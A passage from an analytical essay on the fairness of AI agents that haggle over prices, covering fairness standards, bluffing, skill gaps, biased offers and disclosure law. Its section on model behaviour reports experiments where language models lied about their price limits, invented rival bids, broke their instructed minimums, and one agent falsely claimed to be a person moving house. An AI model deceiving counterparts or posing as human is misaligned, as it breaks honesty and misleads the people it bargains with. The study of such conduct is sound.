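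An agent can apply Wertheimer's standard without studying the other person, but nobody can observe a hypothetical market, especially for a contract between one grocer and one cheese maker. It's also unclear how much pressure the standard should exclude. Someone who forgot her lunch will pay more for a sandwich than she otherwise would, and few people would call that unfair. Kuyumcuoğlu, in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge*, notes that the standard ignores how well off the two sides are, and that the philosopher Ruth Sample considers it conservative.

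Most people judge a price partly against what they are used to paying. In Kahneman and colleagues' best-known example, a hardware store has been selling snow shovels for $15 and raises the price to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. Of 107 people, 82% called this unfair. But when a grocer had to pay 30 cents more for each head of lettuce and passed the increase on, 79% found it acceptable. The researchers conclude that people think customers are entitled to the usual terms and firms to their usual profit, so a firm may raise prices to protect that profit but not to increase it at its customers' expense.

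An agent can easily look up the usual price, but that price may be unfair. If threshold pricing became widespread, there might be no usual price left. Sellers can also influence what counts as usual. When a popular car was in short supply, 71% of people thought it unfair for a dealer to charge $200 above the list price, but only 42% thought it unfair for a dealer to withdraw a $200 discount. A company could therefore set a high list price and let its agent give each person a different discount.

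Equal treatment rules out charging someone more because she is tolerant, although a small order or a costly delivery might justify a higher price. Kahneman and colleagues' respondents reasoned similarly about a grocery chain that charged 5% more in the one community where it had no competitors, even though its costs there were the same. 76% called the practice unfair. But a company can meet this standard by treating everyone equally badly. Applied strictly, the standard would also end haggling, because two similar shoppers can pay different prices when one keeps asking for a discount. A looser version would require only that the agent follow the same rules with everyone, which would still favour persistent people.

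A company passes a publicity test if it could openly defend how it sets prices. The philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis has a related view, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that people treat others disrespectfully when they would have reason to feel shame or guilt about stating their justification. To defend threshold pricing openly, a company would have to tell a customer that it gave her a worse offer because it expected her to put up with it.

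The test has to apply to the method rather than to each figure, since few negotiators could bargain well after revealing their reservation price. Public reaction is also an imperfect guide. In the survey, 74% of people thought it unfair for a store to auction a scarce doll just before Christmas, but only 21% thought so when the proceeds went to UNICEF, even though the winning bidder could pay just as much.

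An offer just above someone's threshold might happen to equal half the gains, the market price or the usual price. It would still fail the tests of equal treatment and publicity, because those tests concern the agent's reason for making the offer. They therefore supply the missing step in the argument, which is that an agent takes unfair advantage of a person when it gives her worse terms because she will tolerate them. Someone who thinks only the final price matters will reject this step, but it explains why only one of two customers who pay the same amount might have a complaint.

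### A supplier, a shopper and a refund

The standards give different answers in the kinds of bargains that agents might conduct. Consider three:

- **Supplier:** A grocer's agent asks a cheese maker with sales of $100,000 a year to wait 35 days longer for payment, with nothing in return. She borrows at 10%, so this costs her about $960 a year. The grocer borrows at 5% and gains about $480.
- **Shopper:** A mattress is listed at £940. The shop would take £800, and a shopper would pay up to £940. It is late and she is tired, so the agent stops conceding at £920. It would have gone down to £870 for someone more alert.
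- **Refund:** A company owes a customer £200 for a faulty product. She asks for the full amount. The agent offers £60, then suggests splitting the difference at £130.

| Standard | Supplier | Shopper | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | Unfair: there is no gain to split | Unfair: an equal split is £870 | Unfair if the agent counts the £200 as already hers |
| Market price | Unfair if other buyers would pay her sooner on similar terms | Unfair if similar mattresses cost less elsewhere | No answer: there is no market for the refund |
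| Usual price | Unfair unless the grocer's usual profit is at risk | Fair: £920 is below the list price | Unfair if the company usually pays in full |
| Equal treatment | Fair if similar suppliers get the same terms | Unfair: tiredness doesn't justify a higher price | Fair if everyone gets the same fraction |
| Publicity | Unfair if the agent asks for as long a delay as she will stand | Unfair | Unfair |

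The delay costs the cheese maker twice as much as it earns the grocer, so the grocer couldn't compensate her fully and still come out ahead. She might accept it as part of a larger deal, such as one where the grocer sells her cheese in 40 more stores, and the agent should then judge the whole deal. Many people would also be more lenient if the grocer were in trouble. In Kahneman and colleagues' survey, 68% accepted a 5% wage cut when the company was losing money, and 23% did when it was making money. Requiring equal treatment protects her least, because a grocer can meet that standard by imposing the same delay on every small supplier.

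The tired shopper may leave pleased with her £20 discount, but she has paid £50 more because she was tired. Some philosophers think people have a weaker claim to protection when they are responsible for their own vulnerability, and she chose to shop late. That might excuse a slightly higher price, but not an agent that prolongs the conversation to wear her out. On Ferguson's account, her consent also depends on whether she can still think properly about the offer. An agent that noticed slow or confused replies could hold its price until the next day at almost no cost. Industry West's discount codes already give shoppers 48 hours to decide.

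The company already owes the customer her £200 refund, so they aren't bargaining over gains from trade. Suppose a complaint or lawsuit would bring her only £50 after her time and costs. An agent that treated £50 as her reservation price and £200 as the company's would calculate that they had £150 to divide and that £125 was fair, which would make its offer of £130 look generous. But the agent would be counting her own money as a gain to share. Splitting the difference is unfair here because she asked only for what the company owed her.

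The non-worseness claim applies only to someone who has a right not to deal, so it doesn't help the company, which has no right to keep the money. If the agent gets her to accept £130 by making clear that she will otherwise receive nothing, that also fits Ferguson's description of coercion as a threat to do something impermissible, and her agreement wouldn't be valid consent.

The agent can still bargain when the facts are in doubt. If a £200 product was equally likely to have been faulty or to have broken through the customer's carelessness, a payment of £100 could reflect that uncertainty. The chance that she will give up does not justify paying her less. The agent could also offer her something she might prefer to the refund, such as £220 to spend in the shop, as long as she can still choose £200 in cash.

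## Bluffing, false claims and honest bargaining

An agent can treat people unfairly without saying anything false, and it may also get a better price by misleading them. Human negotiators tolerate some ways of misleading the other side and condemn others, so a standard for agents has to distinguish four acts. The bicycle seller, who would accept $60, could do any of them.

| Act | What the seller's agent might say | Usual view among human negotiators |
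|---|---|---|
| Staying silent about the limit | "I'd rather not give my lowest price." | Accepted |
| Misstating the limit | "I can't go below $80." | Expected, but philosophers dispute whether it is wrong |
| Inventing facts | "A neighbour has offered me $95." | Common, but much harder to defend |
| Pretending to be human or to have human needs | "I need this to pay my rent." | No convention covers software; few would defend a false story of hardship |

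If the agent stays silent, the buyer has to make her own guess. If she insists on a quarter of the gains, a false limit of $80 raises the most she will pay from $90 to $95. If she believes the neighbour's invented $95 bid, she thinks only $5 is left to divide and will pay up to $98.75. In both cases the agent exploits her sense of fairness by giving her false figures to apply it to.

The seller could also claim a limit of $95, which would cost a buyer who believed it just as much, but she has less reason to believe it than a claim about a rival bid. People know that stated limits often change, and she can test one by refusing and waiting for a better offer. Refusing is riskier when the seller claims to have a rival bid, because she will lose the bicycle if the bid is real.

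A plea of need leaves the figures alone and works on her acceptance threshold instead.

### The poker defence

Albert Carr gave the best-known defence of bluffing in a 1968 article, *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* He compared business to poker, where players hide their strength and nobody thinks worse of them for it. Carr wrote that business has "the impersonal character of a game" (quoted in Lee, *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*) and concluded that, like poker, it has its own ethics.

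Many people behave as if Carr were right. *A Lie Is a Lie* (Sherwood, 2021) describes a simulated negotiation in which 96 MBA students represented a vehicle maker that planned to stop using a part after three years. When the supplier asked how long the contract would last, 55% of the students lied, 43% concealed the truth and 2% told it. In a British survey with 240 responses, consumers thought it less wrong to lie about their finances when buying a car than to tell a waiter falsely that the soup was cold. But the students who lied did so about a fact that determined what the contract was worth, which goes well beyond bluffing about a price. The frequency of lying is also poor evidence that lying is permissible.

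Carson (1993), in *Second Thoughts About Bluffing*, defends a narrower practice. In his example, a homeowner who would take $80,000 tells a buyer that $90,000 is the lowest price she will accept. Carson argues that this typically isn't a lie, because such statements don't carry the usual assurance of truth in a negotiation.

Sherwood replies that such an agreement would make the statements pointless. If a salesperson said aloud, "My boss won't allow a discount, though that may not be true," the customer would learn nothing. People who bluff hope the other side will believe them, at least a little, so they can't claim that everyone has agreed not to believe such statements.

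In *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation*, Strudler (2023) says Sherwood's argument proves too much. In the parlour game Liar, Liar, players agree to hear lies without knowing which statements will be false, and the lies still work. But Strudler sees no evidence that people in business agree to this, and instead defends lying about reservation prices on the basis of assumption of risk. Someone who joins a football game can't complain about being tackled, even if he announced beforehand that he didn't consent. The defence requires that the person takes the risk knowingly and voluntarily, and that it is fair to impose it on them. Strudler says it doesn't cover lies told to naive negotiators or lies about what the other side is buying.

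Strudler's main example is a taxi driver in Madrid who told him that his ten boxes were far too many to carry. The driver was inviting a higher offer, but Strudler took him literally, paid the fare so far and rented a car. He now thinks the lie was acceptable because it conveyed the truth that moving the boxes would be expensive. The story supports his critics at least as well, because Strudler didn't know the convention and both sides lost a deal that the driver could have saved by naming a high price. Dees and Cramton (1995), in *Deception and Mutual Trust*, take a position between Strudler and his critics, calling such deception regrettable even when it concerns only a reservation price.

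### Where lawyers draw the line

The American Bar Association publishes model rules of conduct for US lawyers, which most states have used as the basis for their own. Model Rule 4.1(a) bars a lawyer from knowingly making "a false statement of material fact or law to a third person". The official commentary narrows what counts as a material fact. PLI's *Misrepresenting the Client's "Bottom Line"* explains that, by convention, negotiators don't ordinarily take estimates of price or value, or a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement, as statements of material fact. A lawyer whose client would settle for $40,000 can therefore usually say that the client wants at least $50,000.

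Lawyers also generally have no duty to volunteer relevant facts to the other side, according to the commentary in the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Supreme Court Rules* (1985), which follow the ABA's model on this point.

In 2006 the ABA's ethics committee issued an opinion on how the rule applies to negotiation. ABA Journal's *Rules of the Game* describes it as giving lawyers some leeway but setting a line they may not cross. The Law for Lawyers Today's *Must lawyers always tell the truth even when negotiating settlement agreements* (2024) discusses one example, a false claim about a cost that would really be only $20 per employee. The State Bar of Arizona lists another statement of fact from the opinion, whether a witness is available to testify. An invented rival bid is closer to these examples than to a stated limit, because it concerns what someone else has done rather than what the speaker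 will accept.

Under the opinion, a lawyer may also ordinarily hide that they are acting for a client, unless hiding it would be fraudulent. That gives some support to CarEdge's practice of keeping a car buyer anonymous, but not to inventing a human buyer with a life story.

The rule covers only statements that the lawyer knows to be false, so applying it unchanged to AI agents would leave a large gap. Suppose a mattress shop would take £800 but gives its agent a minimum of £900. The agent can then tell a shopper that the shop can't go lower. Nothing in the agent's instructions contradicts this, because the shop has lied by keeping its agent ignorant. A rule for agents would have to cover statements that the principal knows to be false, even if the agent doesn't. The agent could still truthfully say that £900 is the lowest price it has authority to accept.

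### Consumers who never agreed to play

Carr's comparison works best when both sides are professionals who expect bluffs. Strudler's two conditions help explain why a shopper talking to a company's agent is in a different position.

Someone who presses Nibble's button knows that she is haggling, but she may not know that the software might bluff. Shen and Jin found that people think of an algorithm as precise and well informed about the market. If a salesperson says, "I can't go any lower," she may take it as an invitation to keep bargaining, but if a chatbot says it, she may reasonably believe the company programmed it with that limit. According to Sherwood, even Carson accepted by 2005 that not everyone consents to being told false limits, and gave the example of a naive adolescent buying a used car.

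Her choice may not be voluntary either. Sherwood concedes that a tourist who haggles in a bazaar might consent to hearing lies, because nobody needs a souvenir. He doesn't extend this concession to people buying food, clothing, shelter or basic transport, or to managers whose jobs require them to negotiate. A customer seeking a refund for a faulty product has even less choice.

Fairness is the other condition. Strudler argues that a car salesperson who lies about her limit is protecting herself in a way the customer can too. A shopper can bluff back, but a company's agent can learn from thousands of conversations which false limits work, and the shopper can't. The company also doesn't need to lie to protect itself, because its agent can decline to reveal the minimum price.

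The defence therefore holds up much better for a consumer's agent that bluffs a car dealer about its customer's budget than for a shop's agent that bluffs a shopper, because the dealer haggles for a living and is used to bluffs. A supplier such as the cheese maker falls in between. She knows that buyers bluff, but she may be unable to walk away from her largest customer. None of this excuses inventing bids or personal histories, which even Strudler's argument doesn't cover.

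### What models do when they bargain

Language models mislead each other in bargaining even when nobody tells them to. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, haggle over cheap goods such as rice and bananas. Each model played both buyer and seller. For up to six rounds, each side sent a message and an offer at the same time, and they traded at the midpoint of their offers once the buyer's met or exceeded the seller's.

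The researchers varied which agents were told the other side's reservation price. Uninformed agents were told only the range that price came from. GPT-5.2, which was given both reservation prices, scored the conversations for honesty and credulity from 0 to 4. For honesty, 0 means an outright lie about one's own reservation price, 1 means misleading claims that are technically true, and 2 means withholding information without misleading anyone. For credulity, 2 means judging the other side's claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them. The table gives the range of average scores across the five models.

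| Who knows the other side's limit | Seller's share of the gains | Honesty about own limit | Credulity of uninformed agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 43–50% | Not scored | Not scored |
| Seller only | 28–42% | 1.04–1.25 (seller) | 2.25–2.58 |
| Buyer only | 62–68% | 1.01–1.26 (buyer) | 2.35–2.69 |
| Neither | 46–60% | 0.96–1.81 (both) | 1.44–2.05 |

An agent that kept quiet about its limit would score 2, so these models typically did something worse. Estimates of how often they lied outright vary by judge. When only one side was informed, GPT-5.2, judging the two Claude models and itself, gave 4% to 7% of informed agents a score of 0, while a second judge, GLM 5.2, gave that score to 10% to 25%. One of the researchers also scored 20 conversations and was stricter than either model, so the lower figures are probably too low.

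In one conversation, Claude Opus 4.7 was selling a loaf of bread and would have taken $1.32. It told the buyer it couldn't go below $2.30 and sold the loaf at that price, which gave it almost three-quarters of the gains.

On average, though, the informed and misleading side did worse, as the second column shows. Uninformed agents made bold opening offers, about two-thirds of them beyond what the other side could accept, and ended up ahead despite conceding a lot. Informed agents opened more softly and conceded more. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was buying bottled water and knew that the seller would accept $3.03. It could buy the same water elsewhere for $4.88, but claimed that most stores charged well under $4. It still paid $4.10, more than the $3.96 that would have split the gains equally.

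These models bargained with copies of themselves over groceries, so the results don't show how often they would lie to a person or how many people would believe them. Still, given these results, a company can't assume its agent will stay honest just because its instructions don't mention lying.

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared four older and smaller OpenAI models with people who had negotiated the same house sale. The seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. People's offers and final prices centred on about $230,000, while models playing the buyer stuck to $225,000, the seller's minimum. When the researchers varied each side's deadline and outside option, the models mostly did not adjust and kept to extreme positions.

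An extreme offer can mislead someone who likes to split the difference, because it moves the halfway point, even though it isn't a false statement. Some models also lied by inventing an outside option, such as another buyer. The model o4-mini did this 7% of the time and GPT-4.1-nano 5%, compared with 3% for people. The models invented alternatives more often when they had no background information about the house and the local market.

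*Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026), which describes a trial in which Claude agents traded on behalf of the company's employees, gives a small example of the fourth act. While arranging for an employee to spend a day with a colleague's dog, one agent apologised for a slow reply and said it had been busy "moving into my new place". Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing a person chatting online, and warns that such inventions would be a risk in a real market without more safeguards.

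Nobody lost anything, and the day with the dog went ahead. But a person who heard the same excuse from a seller might become more patient or more generous. Another employee had asked for an agent that bargained like a cowboy down on his luck, and it pleaded poverty while wiping away tears. The house move is much more troubling, because it was plausible and no one had asked for it, while nobody at Anthropic would have believed in the cowboy.

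### What honesty would cost the principal

An honesty rule could let agents keep their limits secret but ban the other three acts. Allowing that secrecy matters a great deal, because forcing agents to reveal their limits could be very expensive. In the house sale, three of Shah and colleagues' models often revealed the seller's limit early, against their instructions. Their median prices ranged from $225,000 to $228,500, compared with $230,000 for people, and the lowest left the seller with no gain. Disclosure may not be the whole reason, since a fourth model also sold for $225,000, and the researchers don't list it among those that revealed the limit early in conversation. But an agent can reveal its limit and still get a reasonable price. In one of Miceli-Barone and colleagues' conversations, a GPT-5.2 seller truthfully admitted that its minimum for some bananas was $1.20 and got $1.55,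 five cents short of an equal split.

No experiment has compared the same agent with and without permission to lie. The closest evidence is a test in which Miceli-Barone and colleagues removed the messages and left only the offers. When GPT-5.2 sellers knew the buyer's limit, their prices fell short of an equal split by 17.8% of the gains with messages and 9.5% without. In the bicycle sale, those prices would be about $73 and $76. Talking didn't help these sellers, even though much of what they wrote was misleading.

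Agents trained only to maximise profit may lose more if they cannot make false claims. Training a small model, Qwen3-8B, as a buyer in two different ways made it less honest both times. When it knew the seller's limit, one version would have paid about $71 for the bicycle with messages and almost $80 without them. The other would have paid about $74 either way. This comparison removed both sides' messages, including the true ones, so the effect on price of banning only false statements could be quite different. As a seller, the profit-trained model got higher prices but closed fewer deals.

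The ban on invented facts seems to cost sellers on Xianyu little. When added to price tracking, FishBargain's other components, including its persuasive techniques, together raised the average price by the equivalent of 30 cents for a bicycle listed at $120 with a minimum of $60.

An agent can often avoid a false claim by changing only its wording. "I can't go below £920" is false if the shop would take £800, but "I'm not offering less than £920 today" is true as long as the agent keeps to it. The true version is just as firm, and the shopper can still decide to come back tomorrow.

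Refusing to pretend to be human could cost an agent's principal more. Godazgar and colleagues found that players labelled as AI earned 18% less, and an agent that passes for a person might avoid some of that loss. Its principal therefore has a strong reason to permit this lie, which is the one counterparts are least prepared for.

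## Unequal bargaining ability

A buyer who haggles for a living pays less for a used car than a shy one, and few people would call that unfair if neither side lied. AI agents could make such differences in bargaining ability larger and harder to see. Anthropic's Project Deal, run in December 2025 and published in April 2026, tested what a weaker agent costs its principal and whether the principal notices.

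### Stronger and weaker agents in Project Deal

Sixty-nine Anthropic employees each received $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Their agents then bargained with each other on Slack without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees later met to exchange the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

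Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model, and nobody knew about the difference until the end. People carried out only the deals from one all-Opus run, so no employee lost real money by having Haiku.

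Anthropic estimated the model's effect on price from 161 items that sold in at least two runs. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12, though less so relative to the mean of $20.05. Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38 in one run, and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65 in another. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Part of the price gap may come from Opus finding better trading partners, since the agents chose whom to deal with. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

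Afterwards, employees rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06, both almost exactly in the middle. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher.

The rankings are weak evidence that people can't tell a good agent from a bad one. Most of the 28 people preferred Opus, and with a sample that small, the split could be chance or a real preference (p = 0.345). They also ranked whole bundles of goods, so someone whose Haiku agent found a book she had wanted for years could sensibly prefer that run even if she overpaid by $2. The fairness ratings are stronger evidence because they concern single deals and show no sign of the price gap.

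### People who bargain alone

A shopper haggling with a company's agent has even less information than these employees, who saw the results of all four runs before they answered the survey. She sees one price for one mattress. If the agent bargains much better than she does, she may not be able to tell from the conversation.

Project Deal doesn't show how a person would fare against an agent, because agents did the bargaining on both sides. The employees only judged the results, in a friendly market with their colleagues. A person who haggles for herself may sense that the agent is pushing her and walk away. She also has a limit on what she will accept, which may protect her from offers that a weak model would take. Nobody measured whether the employees would have bargained better or worse than Haiku.

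Chen and Huang's supply-chain experiment comes closer to her situation, because human retailers bargained directly with language models playing suppliers. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, report that the models reproduced many patterns from bargaining between people, but bargained stably only with outside guidance on the minimum profit to accept.

Other results depend on which model people are compared with. In the chip-trading game studied by Qian and colleagues, groups of people and groups of language models achieved comparable total gains, though people and models never played each other. *PieArena* (2026) compares agents with people on business school negotiation cases, using 167 human sessions from an elite school, and concludes that the best agents negotiate at the level of MBA students. In a post about *PieArena*, its developers say their agents outperform trained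 Yale MBAs.

Most shoppers and small suppliers have had no such training, and a company can also tell its agent to be competitive, as Herold and colleagues did with their chatbot. A company can therefore probably get an agent that out-bargains most of its customers, but no one has yet measured how much customers lose this way in a real market.

### How large the gap can become

Simulations between agents give a better idea of the possible range. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over real electronics, vehicles and homes. The buyer's agent had a budget, and the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The researchers compared the deals that DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators, made with itself to those it made with three weaker models.

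Weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more, while weaker sellers received 9.5% less on average and 14.13% less in the worst case. Zhu and colleagues describe the sellers' shortfall as lost profit, but the figures are falls in the sale price, so the percentage loss in profit would be larger. A shop that pays $80 for something and normally sells it for $100 makes $20. If its agent settles for 9.5% less, it makes $10.50. The models in the weaker group are now old, though small businesses may well use old or cheap models for routine work.

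The agents also failed the buyers they represented. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, went over the buyer's budget in 11.76% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.25%, while six of the nine models stayed below 3%. Overspending was worse when the budget was low, so it would harm people with little money most. When the budget was generous, many agents revealed it when the seller asked, and some then paid more than the retail price. Larger budgets also generally brought smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly nine percentage points between the budget levels where buyers did best and worst, so telling an agent about a larger budget may raise the price the buyer pays.

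*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger tournament run by Yale researchers. Five models bargained in every combination, for 15,000 negotiations in all. Each pair bargained over the same 600 items, and a deal could benefit both sides for 400 of them. The seller posted a price first, and the talks lasted at most ten rounds. The table gives the average share of the gains each model won when it made a deal.

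| Model | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% |

The strongest seller, OpenAI's o3, opened at about three times its own minimum and then came down quickly. If it were selling the bicycle, it would ask about $182, while the other models would ask between $118 and $128. Each round it gave up an average of 55% of the distance between its price and its minimum, so it would next drop its price by $67 to about $115, which is still more than the bicycle is worth to the buyer. It took 88.4% of the gains against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the buyer that conceded fastest, and 67.7% against a copy of itself. Those shares are equivalent to bicycle prices of $95 and $87.

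Some sellers accepted less than their own minimum, which their instructions explicitly prohibited. In the 200 cases where no price could benefit both sides, GPT-4.1 did this in 11.5% of its negotiations with o3 as the buyer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. With any other model as the buyer, sellers took such losses in at most 0.4% of cases on average. The non-worseness claim does not justify these deals, because it applies only when both sides benefit. o3 had no access to the sellers' minimums, so a company using it might not know that the other side had lost money.

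General ability doesn't always decide who gets the larger share. Liang and Xu tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 supply-chain negotiations. Within one company's range, the better model usually did better. When GPT-5.2 was the seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer won 37.9% of the gains and a buyer using the weaker GPT-5-mini won 35.2%. But Alibaba's best Qwen model kept only 27% when selling to OpenAI's and Google's leading models, the worst result among the three companies' top models. The delay costs stated in each side's instructions affected the split far more than the choice of model did.

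### Whether skill makes a deal unfair

There is a good case for letting skilled agents use their skill. A person who prepares well for a negotiation does nothing wrong by getting a better price, and strong bargainers often help both sides by finding deals that weaker ones miss. In Liang and Xu's simulations, the strongest models achieved 98.9% of the possible total gains, before accounting for delay, compared with 91.0% for the weakest. The weakest also accepted contracts that lost one side money in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did. In the Yale tournament, o3 took the largest shares and also closed the most deals.

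When people bargain with each other, though, the person who gets the worse deal can often find out and respond. A car buyer who hears that her neighbour paid $1,000 less can complain, go elsewhere next time or take a friend who haggles well. The Project Deal ratings suggest that people with weaker agents might do none of these, because they don't notice that they got a worse deal. A single deal doesn't become unfair just because the buyer misjudged the seller's skill. But if buyers never discover the difference, a company faces little pressure to offer better terms, and the same people can lose repeatedly.

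It also matters what the agent uses its skill for. An agent makes both sides better off if it notices that a cheese maker would happily wait for payment in return for more shelf space. An agent that starts very high and concedes only to people who resist is mainly finding out who will resist. Bergemann and colleagues describe o3's method as price discrimination, because buyers pay different prices depending on how hard they push back. The agent needs no data about a buyer or estimate of her acceptance threshold, but she pays more because she is accommodating, as she would under threshold pricing. The same objection applies, even if the company gives its agent identical instructions for every customer.

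### Worse terms for some groups

Bargaining can also produce worse terms for people of a particular sex or race. For *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car*, Ayres and Siegelman (1995) sent more than 300 pairs of trained testers to car dealerships. All the testers followed the same bargaining script, but dealers quoted significantly lower prices to white men than to women or Black testers. Dealers may have been guessing how much different groups would pay, although the evidence did not clearly favour any one explanation.

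An agent that learns from past deals could arrive at the same guess without anyone intending it. It doesn't have to see the customer, because a name or delivery address can reveal a lot about her. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) asked language models for advice about named people in situations such as negotiating over a car. The advice tended to disadvantage people whose names are common among women and racial minorities, and people with names associated with Black women fared worst. Giving the model a relevant figure counteracted the bias, which suggests that an agent with a firm reference price might discriminate less than one that has to judge a suitable offer itself.

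How a customer writes could have a similar effect. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) found in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* that language models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, even when the text didn't mention race. The study did not test bargaining, but an agent that haggles by chat reads the same kind of text.

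Unequal results can also come from the customer's side. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) had different people instruct the same model to bargain for them. According to Liang and Xu, the results reproduced and amplified differences between the people who wrote the instructions, and Anthropic notes that demographic characteristics were among the factors that mattered. An agent that treats everyone identically can still leave some groups worse off. In Shen and Jin's studies, poorer participants adjusted an algorithm's price less when they made a counteroffer. To detect this, a company would have to compare the final prices customers get as well as its agent's opening offers.

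### Restraint, better agents and fixed prices

One remedy is for the stronger side to hold back. A company can do this by limiting how much its prices depend on haggling. For example, if persistent shoppers get 15% off a mattress, the company could require its agent to give at least 10% off to everyone who starts to haggle, even if they don't push for it. The company might then cut the largest discount, which would hurt good hagglers but still narrow the gap between shoppers. A general rule that strong negotiators go easy on weak ones would be hard to apply, because strength depends on the role and the opponent, and neither side can see the other's limit.

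An agent that buys from small suppliers could also ask them to confirm that a price covers their costs before they sign. This would slow the deal by a minute and catch some mistakes like those GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made against o3. It would not help a supplier who makes a small profit but could have gotten much better terms.

Another option is to give the weaker side its own good agent. *AI meets Negotiation Expertise*, a podcast page about research with 120 experienced negotiators, reports that buyers gained 48.2% more than their counterparts when only the buyers had AI support, and sellers gained 40.6% more when only the sellers had it. Joint gains rose by 84.4% when both sides used it effectively. A podcast summary is weak evidence for such large effects, but the direction of the effects is plausible.

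A more careful experiment found a smaller benefit. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) had 243 people play the chip-trading game in groups of three, with access to an AI that either suggested moves, commented on the player's own plans or took a turn for them. Groups that could hand over their turns achieved about 62% of the greatest possible gains, compared with 54% for earlier groups without AI, but the difference was no longer significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The other two kinds of help made no significant difference. Roughly half of the benefit from handing over turns went to players who didn't do so, because the agents made them better offers. One obstacle to achieving this benefit is that participants preferred the version that only suggested moves.

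Even if everyone had the same agent, the gains might not be shared equally. When o3 bargained with a copy of itself in the Yale tournament, the seller still got more than two-thirds of the gains. A company also has more past deals to learn from than any of its customers, and more reason to refine its agent's instructions. Paying for an agent is harder to justify on small purchases. A 2% lower price saves $712 on a $35,600 car, far more than CarEdge's $40 fee, but only about £17 on an £870 mattress, and few people would pay for an agent to save that.

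Fixed prices remove the problem of unequal skill, because a shy shopper pays the same as a professional haggler and an agent can't learn who gives in easily. But the seller still chooses the price and may set it high. Some people who would have bargained for a price they could afford then buy nothing, as many of ZipRecruiter's potential customers did when it charged everyone $249. In supply contracts, a fixed price also rules out trades that can help both sides, such as a discount for earlier payment.

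A shop could avoid some of these drawbacks by keeping its agent and also offering a fixed price to anyone who doesn't want to haggle. If the mattress shop set that price at £940, its full list price, it would protect nobody, since shoppers can already pay that by ignoring the chatbot. At £870, about what successful hagglers paid for the Eve Sleep mattress in 2024, a shopper would lose little by declining to bargain, though the most determined hagglers might still get £862. The shop could set the fixed price each month from the average its agent had recently accepted. For an undisputed refund, the fixed amount is what the company owes.

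## What disclosure can and cannot do

A shopper can choose between haggling and a fixed price only if she knows that both are available. Several governments now require companies to disclose something about the software or the data behind a price. None of these rules gives her a way to judge the offer in front of her, which is what she needs most.

### Five things to disclose

A company that uses an AI agent could disclose five things, each of which might change a different decision.

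| What the company discloses | What a person might then do |
|---|---|
| That she is dealing with an AI | Ask for a human, or discount a plea of hardship |
| Whom the agent works for | Keep her budget and deadline to herself |
| That the price is personalised | Check what the item costs elsewhere, or when she is logged out |
| What data the agent uses | Withhold the data, or correct a mistake in it |
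| That the first price is negotiable | Make a counteroffer |

A mattress shopper would probably save the most money by learning that the price is negotiable. If she doesn't know she can haggle and pays the £940 list price, she misses the £70 that McGowan saved. Nibble's button shows shoppers who notice it that they can haggle, but none of the disclosure laws described below requires a shop to say so.

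A chatbot on a mattress shop's own website obviously works for the shop. On a marketplace such as Xianyu, a buyer might mistake the seller's agent for a neutral helper and reveal the most she would pay. Disclosing whom the agent represents could prevent that mistake, but a company could also benefit from the disclosure, since the Osaka results suggest that it might win the agent sympathy.

A list of the data an agent uses is hard for shoppers to use unless they also know how the data affects the price. A shopper who learns that an agent looks at her past purchases can't tell whether her loyalty will earn her a discount or mark her as someone willing to pay more.

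### What the law requires

| Law | What a company must disclose | Applies from | Does it protect business suppliers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | That people "are interacting with an AI system" | 2 August 2026 | Yes, when a person deals with the agent directly |
| EU Consumer Rights Directive, Article 6(1)(ea) | "that the price was personalised on the basis of automated decision-making" | 28 May 2022 | No |
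| California Business and Professions Code, section 17941 | That a bot is a bot, if the company would otherwise be using it to deceive | 1 July 2019 | Possibly |
| New York Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act | "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" | 10 November 2025 | No |
| Connecticut SB 4 | "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" | 1 February 2027 | No |

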